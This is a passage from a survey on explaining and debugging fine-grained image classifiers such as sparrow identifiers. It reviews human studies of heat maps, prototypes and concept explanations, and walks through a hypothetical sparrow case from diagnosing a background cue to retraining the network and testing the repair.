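Suppose the classifier gives Chipping Sparrow a probability of 0.5 and American Tree Sparrow 0.4, and the comparator scores the two pairs at 0.3 and 0.7. The products are 0.15 and 0.28, so the label changes to American Tree Sparrow. With a ResNet-50 as the classifier, re-ranking improved accuracy on all three datasets:

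| Photographs | Classifier alone | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB), pretrained on iNaturalist | 85.83% | 88.59% |
| Birds (CUB), pretrained on ImageNet | 62.98% | 74.46% |
| Cars, 196 models | 89.73% | 91.06% |
| Dogs, 120 breeds | 85.82% | 86.31% |

The weaker bird classifier improved the most. A comparator trained for one bird classifier also improved others, though the whole process took about seven times as long as running the classifier alone. Because the comparator is a separate network with its own training, its corrections don't explain why the classifier preferred the wrong species. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows how the labels were re-ranked but not how the classifier arrived at them.

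In *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (2021), Chang, Pang and colleagues showed 200 participants a photograph of a bird and asked which of five other photographs showed the same species. They then selected 50 participants with low, middling and high scores, who had together failed 2,407 trials. When these 50 tried again with parts of the bird highlighted, they corrected 53.39% of their errors on average.

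The highlights came from a network that selects regions useful for classifying the species but leaves out those that match what ordinary people mention in captions, on the theory that beginners need to see what they overlook. Three highlights worked best, and with seven, people found the picture too cluttered.

But Chang and colleagues do not report a second attempt without highlights. Someone who guessed at random would reverse 20% of the failures, or 25% if they remembered and avoided their earlier answer. Some of the failures were also slips that a second look would fix, since the researchers selected trials that people had failed. Other highlights are a better comparison. People reversed 40.02% of their failures when the highlights showed regions that beginners already notice, and 47.05% when they showed all the regions the classifier found useful. The choice of regions therefore added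 6 to 13 points.

The low, middle and high scorers gained about equally, at 52.63%, 52.91% and 54.91%. But these participants learned to tell birds apart, like the students in the counterfactual teaching experiments, and were not asked to judge a classifier's mistake.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied a task closer to the sparrow problem. They had 342 people each classify ten photographs as Le Conte's Sparrows or Savannah Sparrows. Some worked alone, some saw only a model's label, and others also saw which of six attributes, such as "striped chest", the model had detected. One group could also change the attributes and watch the label update. The model was wrong about two of the ten birds.

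In a parallel study, 363 people sorted genuine emails from fraudulent ones. Seeing the attributes barely raised their overall accuracy, from 81% with the label alone to 83%. But when the model was wrong, seeing the attributes raised their accuracy from 55% to 68%. Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues found that attributes helped more than the label alone only when the task seemed hard, the attributes were easy to recognise, and people changed them.

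Attributes let a beginner correct a model's label without knowing which traits distinguish the species. Someone who has never heard of a Savannah Sparrow can see whether a bird's chest is striped, and the model can then match the stripes to a species. This works only if the trait is visible, and a successful correction doesn't show that the model used the chest in its original prediction.

### When the reader knows the birds

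Other explanations require beginners to know already which traits distinguish the classes. If a heat map highlights a sparrow's head, beginners can't tell whether the head distinguishes the two species, so almost any map that falls on the bird will look reasonable. The quality testers in the planted-fault studies could at least recognise dog breeds. An expert can notice the wrong label without the explanation, then use it to consider whether the network relied on a trait that separates the two species.

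In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The users' knowledge of birds ranged from almost none to professional. They saw one correct identification and two errors, with four kinds of explanation. In one error, Merlin mistook a Marsh Wren for a House Wren. An experienced birder who also worked with AI thought the heat map showed how this happened, because it did not highlight the areas that distinguish wren species. The Marsh Wren, for example, has a white eyebrow that the House Wren lacks.

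This is how an expert should read a heat map, but it still did not diagnose Merlin's error. Kim and colleagues had no access to the app's network, so they drew the explanations themselves and told the participants so. The expert knew which region should have mattered, but the heat map could not show which region the network had used.

Many users complained that the heat maps only highlighted the whole bird. Fourteen of the 20 picked prototypes as their favourite explanation because they could compare birds one part at a time, as birders do. Some experienced users found the attributes too vague and wanted terms such as "wingbar" instead of "long beak". One pointed out that very few species can be told apart by their feet.

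However, people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. Participants in the HIVE studies accepted more than half of the wrong predictions that ProtoPNet explained. Yet they said that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2% more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk task.

The Merlin users wanted to know when to trust the app, how to identify birds themselves, and how to take photographs that would work with the app. One user already avoided blurred pictures and chose side views. An explanation that correctly attributed an error to the camera angle would help such a person even if it revealed little about the network.

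Two users worried about persuasive explanations of wrong answers. A learner could memorise the wrong field marks, and someone who reported a bird under the wrong name could add a bad label to the data that trains the next model. Some evidence supports the first worry. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which deliberately incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at classifying birds. In a similar study of architectural styles, people also did worse afterwards when they worked without the AI.

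Familiarity with the subject changes how people judge explanations. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 people example-based explanations of a classifier's right and wrong answers for handwritten digits. When the digits came from Kannada, an Indian script the participants didn't know, their response times and ratings of correctness and helpfulness differed greatly from those for familiar digits.

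Expertise in machine learning does not seem to make up for unfamiliarity with the classes. In the 2021 study, 11 researchers repeated the ImageNet task. With Grad-CAM, they were right 68.00% of the time, compared with 72.58% for lay users. With the nearest photographs, they were right 76.67% of the time, compared with 76.08% for lay users. Understanding how Grad-CAM works did not seem to help, though the groups of five and six researchers are too small for firm conclusions.

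Bird experts are rarely tested directly. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) had experts in ornithology and birding rank explanations by how useful they were for distinguishing two species. The rankings show whether the explanations mention good field marks, but not whether the experts would find the cause of a network's error.

### Letting a model read the explanation

Experiments with people are slow, so some researchers use language models as simulated users instead. *ConSim* (2025) gives models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 lists of important concepts. Simulating users this way allows far larger experiments, but *ConSim* presents it as an approximation, not a replacement for human studies.

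A model can be a poor substitute for human readers when testing explanations of similar bird species. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) asked people to identify one of five similar species from a short list of its traits. For the American Goldfinch, a "listener" model that read the explanations was right 100% of the time, but people were right only 52% of the time. The traits described the bird's colours, which people could mistake for those of a Wilson's Warbler.

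Multimodal models that are shown the material also have trouble imitating people. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni predict how 673 people had responded to short videos. The models agreed with the participants much less than people agreed with one another. Although reactions to videos are more subjective than judgements about a sparrow's label, overtrust is also a human reaction, and a simulated user that doesn't overtrust would miss the main problem in the HIVE results.

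A multimodal model can instead describe visual explanations in words for a human reader. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), models wrote text about images of explanations, and participants saw the text below each image. The researchers had first compared prompts by checking the resulting texts against explanations written by experts. Such text could help a beginner who doesn't know what a heat map means. But the study measured how well people felt they understood and how much they trusted what they saw, and a fluent paragraph could raise both without helping anyone notice a wrong label.

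## Confirming a cause and repairing the model

Confirming a suspected cause requires changing it and checking whether the errors go away. This section follows an example of one confusion, with invented counts, from the first suspicion to a retrained network.

### From a frequent confusion to a tested cause

The first step is to choose a cell of the confusion matrix with enough errors to study. CUB has too few test photographs per species for this, so suppose researchers have 400 other photographs labelled American Tree Sparrow. Their network assigns the same label to 340 of them and labels the other 60 Chipping Sparrow. In 400 photographs of Chipping Sparrows, it makes the opposite mistake only 12 times.

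The researchers remove the label errors first. Two bird experts examine the 60 photographs, mixed with 60 that the network classified correctly, without seeing any labels or predictions. They identify eight of the supposed errors as Chipping Sparrows and can't identify the bird in another four, which leaves 48 errors. The training labels need checking too. The maps in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* trace an error to particular training images, so they could help the researchers choose which labels to check.

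Next, the researchers map the difference between the two species' logits for each of the 48 photographs. In 36 of them, the strongest evidence for the Chipping Sparrow lies on the line through the eye. This suggests that the network makes these errors because it treats the eye line as a mark of the Chipping Sparrow, a hypothesis that a test could refute.

To test the eye line hypothesis, they paint out the eye line and change nothing else, which corrects the label in 15 of the 48 photographs. As a control, they paint out a strip of the same size on the bird's back, which corrects 13. The hypothesis fails because the control corrects almost as many labels. In many photographs, the Chipping Sparrow's score was probably so little above the correct class's score that almost any disturbance could reverse their order.

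The researchers now notice that 30 of the 48 birds are standing on lawns. They replace the lawns with gravel, which is equally rare behind both species in the training set. As the control this time, they replace each lawn with a different one. A weedy field would be a poor substitute for the lawns if tree sparrows often appeared in such fields in the training set, because it could correct the label by adding evidence for the tree sparrow.

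| Edit | Photographs | Labels corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Eye line painted out | 48 | 15 |
| Control: strip of the back painted out | 48 | 13 |
| Lawn replaced with gravel | 30 | 22 |
| Control: lawn replaced with another lawn | 30 | 4 |

As a further check, the researchers make the reverse edit, putting a lawn behind each of 100 correctly labelled tree sparrows photographed away from lawns. The network misclassifies 24 of them as Chipping Sparrows, compared with 3 when the new background is gravel.

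Alavi (2026) found in *Peel, Don't Whack* that the choice of control can decide the result. Alavi's procedure uses a model's mistakes to identify possible cues, then tests each one by editing photographs. When Alavi compared the edits with minor pixel changes, the procedure also confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. It confirmed none of them when Alavi used placebo edits as the comparison instead.

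Counting changed labels can also miss a real cause. In another of Alavi's experiments, a network had learned eight planted cues, and changing one rarely changed the label because the other seven outweighed it. A test based on changed labels detected no cues in three of five runs, while a test based on the size of the lead detected all eight. Researchers should therefore record how much the Chipping Sparrow's lead shrinks, even when the label stays the same. They should do the same when they zero a feature, correct a concept or blur a sharp photograph.

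### Finding errors that share a cause

The eye line looked convincing because the researchers had examined only errors. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) gives a stricter test for a failure mode. The error rate must be much higher in images with the attribute than in images of the same class without it.

Suppose the eye line was also the brightest area in 255 of the 340 photographs that the network got right. The error rate is then 12.4% either way, with 36 errors in 291 photographs where the eye line is brightest and 12 in 97 where it isn't. Ten errors picked for their bright eye lines would look persuasive, even though the eye line is brightest just as often when the network is right. If 51 of the correctly labelled birds stood on lawns, the error rate is 30 out of 81, or 37%, for birds on lawns, compared with 6% elsewhere.

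Someone must suspect that lawns matter before making this calculation. *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that helps users notice such patterns. The user picks two classes in a confusion matrix, and the tool displays their images with those that have similar features close together. Selecting a region sorts its images by true and predicted class, so misclassified cats appear beside the correctly labelled dogs they resemble. The user can then collect image segments that share a pattern, such as grass, and save them as a concept. The tool measures how unevenly the concept is spread between the two classes in the training data and how strongly it pushes predictions towards the wrong class.

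Ahn and colleagues tested the tool on a cat-and-dog classifier with planted cues. Eleven participants used the full tool, and another 11 had only a confusion matrix and a list of images with their labels and the model's confidence. Eight people with the full tool discovered that the classifier associated cages with cats, compared with two in the other group. Seven people with the full tool and one without it discovered that the classifier associated grass with dogs. Almost everyone in both groups missed two subtler cues.

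A group can be found and still be given the wrong name. When an expert examined the "cage" concept, the images that matched it best also contained leashes, tiles and floor rugs. The classifier had apparently learned stripes and grids in general, so removing cages from the photographs would have fixed only part of the problem.

Ahn and colleagues also tried a repair. For the training images most strongly associated with a concept, they removed the part of each image's feature vector v that points in the concept's direction c:

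v′ = v − [(v·c) / (c·c)] c

Doing this to 200 images for grass raised accuracy from 91.8% to 93.2%. As a control, doing the same to 200 random images lowered accuracy to 91.5%.

Automatic methods usually group errors by the similarity of their features and then describe each group in words. *HiBug2* (2025) cites several studies in which these groups often lacked a clear common theme. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) instead groups the errors of a concept bottleneck model by its concept predictions. It first finds the concepts that would change the predicted class most when set to "present" or "absent", then clusters the misclassified images using only those concepts.

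They tested this on Waterbirds, where the known problem groups are land birds on water and waterbirds on land. In the clusters that best matched these groups, 70% to 76% of the images belonged to the matching group, depending on how they trained the model. For Domino, an earlier method, the figures were 17% and 24%.

One cluster contained land birds that the model had labelled as waterbirds. A water background alone does not explain these errors, because the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. Konforti and colleagues traced the errors to the model wrongly predicting the concept "medium size". In the data, about 94% of medium-sized birds were waterbirds, as were all medium-sized birds with a lake behind them. The errors seem to have required both the predicted size and the lake. It is less certain that the wrong size caused the wrong label, because a bottleneck model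 may predict a bird's attributes from its apparent species. The method also works only for models with labelled concepts, and only if those concepts include the real cause.

### Changing the training photographs

Once a test has confirmed the cause, the most direct repair is to change the training data from which the network learned the cue. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, did this for COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with outlines of the objects. Their network recognised the tennis racket in 86.6% of photographs that showed a racket with a person, but in only 41.2% of those that showed a racket without one. When they hid the people, the network's prediction about the racket changed 63% of the time.

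They ran the same test on about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the network's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. Counting how often objects appear together would not have produced the same list. For example, the network relied on the presence of people to recognise toothbrushes, although people were no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in others.

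To repair the network, Plumb and colleagues added edited photographs to the training set so that the misleading object, such as a person, no longer helped to predict the other one, such as a racket. But the edits can become a new cue. If the researchers had covered people with grey boxes only in photographs that contained rackets, every grey box in the training set would have come with a racket. They therefore tried to have equal numbers of edited images with and without the racket.

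The gains varied widely. Plumb and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a network ranks images that contain the object above those that don't. Across the 29 pairs, it rose from 46.2 to 47.3 on balanced data, where the misleading object was no help, and fell from 64.1 to 63.7 on the original data. In a separate task, a network that distinguished runways from streets had relied on aeroplanes. The repair raised its score from 48.9 to 83.2 on the balanced data and lowered it from 95.0 to 92.8 on the original data. Neither task involves lookalike classes, where removing a cue may leave the network with much less evidence.

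In the sparrow example, suppose each species has 500 training photographs, and 300 of the Chipping Sparrows but only 50 of the tree sparrows are on lawns. The researchers add edited copies until each species has 450 photographs on lawns and 450 elsewhere. Both species get 400 copies, so rough edges around pasted birds are equally common in both species overall. But 400 of the 450 tree sparrows on lawns are edited, compared with 150 of the 450 Chipping Sparrows, so the network could still learn that a rough edge on a lawn means a tree sparrow. The final test must therefore use only unedited photographs.

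*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) separated the birds from their backgrounds without outlining every bird by hand. It trained a detector on 287 hand-labelled masks and applied it to the whole Waterbirds training set.

Bad edits can do more harm than the original cue. Alavi deliberately let through some edits that replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label. When these made up 5% of the edits, accuracy on the worst group of images fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, below the 66.5% of the unrepaired network. An editing program that removed a tree sparrow's breast spot along with the lawn would cause similar damage. Generated edits can also fail to change the cue. Only 14% to 43% of those that passed Alavi's automatic check switched the background between land and water.

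### Telling the network what to ignore

People can also correct the explanation and train the network to match. This is easiest with ProtoPNet, whose prototypes come with pictures. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, describe ProtoPDebug, in which a user looks at each prototype and marks those that show something irrelevant, such as sky. The network then trains further with an added penalty:

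penalty = average over all classes of max act(p, f)

Here p is any prototype of the class, f is any patch that the user has forbidden for that class, and act is high when p and f are similar. Forbidding one patch of sky therefore works for every photograph, and the penalty keeps the network from relearning that cue.

In a controlled test on five CUB species, the researchers added coloured squares to the training photographs of three. Marking one example of each square was enough for the network to match one trained without the squares. An older method, which penalises prototype activations outside a marked region, did not reach that level even with a mask for every training photograph.

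They then chose five CUB species whose natural backgrounds misled the network badly. They measured F1, which combines the share of a species' photographs that the network correctly identifies with how often the network is right when it predicts that species. The average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.62. One species improved from 0.67 to 0.83, while another fell from 0.77 to 0.75. These species had the most to gain, so the method would probably help an average species less.

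The corrections also exposed new cues. After the user forbade tree branches for one species, the network learned to rely on a chain instead, and the user had to forbid that too. The user accepted all the prototypes after two rounds of corrections.

For ordinary networks, the usual approach is to penalise attribution in the wrong region. If m is 1 for pixels that may matter and 0 for the rest, and g is the gradient of the prediction at each pixel, a common penalty is

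Σ [(1 − m) × g]², summed over all pixels

Training then minimises this penalty and the classification error together. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, found that the gradient penalty rarely did better than training on labels alone. They argue that heat maps don't reliably show what a network uses, and that reducing the penalty and reducing the error can require opposite changes to the network's weights.

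Tao and Shokri's own method alternates between the goals. One step trains the whole network on the labels. The next shows the network only the important part of the photograph and adjusts an added layer to make the features of the full photograph more like those of that part. They tested this on a real pair of similar species from CUB, the Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak, with a small square marking the beak. Their networks were more accurate on new photographs than networks trained without the squares. But they treat the beak as the only visible difference, although the grosbeak also has brown wing bars. Training a network to focus on the beak could teach it to ignore the wing bars, which it needs when the beak is hidden.

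*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) instead uses several parts, such as a bird's beak and wings, which other models propose and outline automatically. With only 1,500 training images, the method made several networks more accurate on photographs with unusual poses or backgrounds. It needed a second objective that held the network to its original predictions. Without that objective, the heat maps matched the outlines closely, but accuracy dropped severely.

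A corrected heat map is poor evidence that the network has been corrected. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this with pictures of clothing that contained a planted cue (a patch, background or colour cast). Penalties on the heat map moved up to 14 percentage points more of its weight onto the clothing, on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the cue no longer matched the class. Training on pictures masked to show only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. Masking worked best for patches and backgrounds, because a mask can remove them. It didn't reliably help with colour casts, which also cover the clothing.

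Dembinsky and colleagues also measured the change in behaviour directly:

preference = accuracy on the object alone − accuracy on the cue alone

Checking the repair in the sparrow example would mean testing the retrained network on birds cut out of their backgrounds and on lawns without birds. If it still classified most empty lawns as Chipping Sparrows, the repair would have failed, even if its heat maps closely followed the birds.

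### What a repair can break

The last step is to test the repaired network on photographs that played no part in finding the cause or retraining. Suppose the sparrow researchers collect 800 and count the confusions between the two species:

| New photographs | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tree sparrows on lawns | 36 | 15 |
| 300 tree sparrows elsewhere | 18 | 20 |
| 200 Chipping Sparrows on lawns | 2 | 9 |
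| 200 Chipping Sparrows elsewhere | 14 | 8 |

A control copy of the network, retrained for just as long on photographs edited to replace the original lawns with other lawns, still makes 34 errors on Tree Sparrows on lawns, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. The repaired network makes 52 errors in total, down from 70, but it misses more Chipping Sparrows on lawns than before. The lawn had helped it label these birds correctly, even when it couldn't recognise their plumage. If most users photograph Chipping Sparrows in gardens, the repaired network could work less well for them than the original.

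Removing one cue can also leave a network more exposed to another. Alavi explains this with a simplified linear model, in which the correct class's lead is

lead = s(bird) + Σ s(cues that favour the right class) − Σ s(cues that favour the wrong class)

A cue that matches the class in a share ρ of the training photographs has strength s = log[ρ / (1 − ρ)]. If the background matches in 95% of them and a watermark in 90%, their strengths are 2.9 and 2.2. Suppose the bird itself contributes 1.0. In a photograph with a helpful background and a misleading watermark, the correct class then leads by 1.0 + 2.9 − 2.2 = 1.7. Once training has removed the background's influence, the lead becomes 1.0 − 2.2 = −1.2 and the label is wrong.

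Alavi observed this effect with CUB birds pasted onto land and water scenes, using the same two cues. Correcting for the background alone lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds with only a misleading watermark. Correcting for the watermark alone lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on birds with only a misleading background. Either correction still improved accuracy on the worst group, where both cues were misleading, and correcting for both raised it from 66.5% to 98.2%. These shifts would not be visible in an overall accuracy figure, so the test should report every combination of species and cue separately.

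For some confusions, better data helps more than a better explanation. Plumb and colleagues cite a large review of methods meant to make networks generally robust to new kinds of photographs, in which only retraining on vastly more data helped consistently. A similar result for birds comes from PCNN, which re-ranks a classifier's answers by comparing photographs. Pretraining the classifier on iNaturalist instead of ImageNet raised its accuracy on CUB about twice as much as the re-ranking did.

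Image size can also limit which details the network can use. Suppose a network shrinks each photograph to 224 pixels across and the sparrow takes up a quarter of the width, or 56 pixels. A breast spot one-twentieth as long as the bird would be about 3 pixels wide. Penalising attention to the lawn can't restore detail lost in shrinking, but using the original photograph at 448 pixels would double the spot's width. To test whether this helps, the researchers could train one copy of the network at each size, compare them on the 20 photographs of tree sparrows away from lawns that are still misclassified, and confirm any gain on new photographs.
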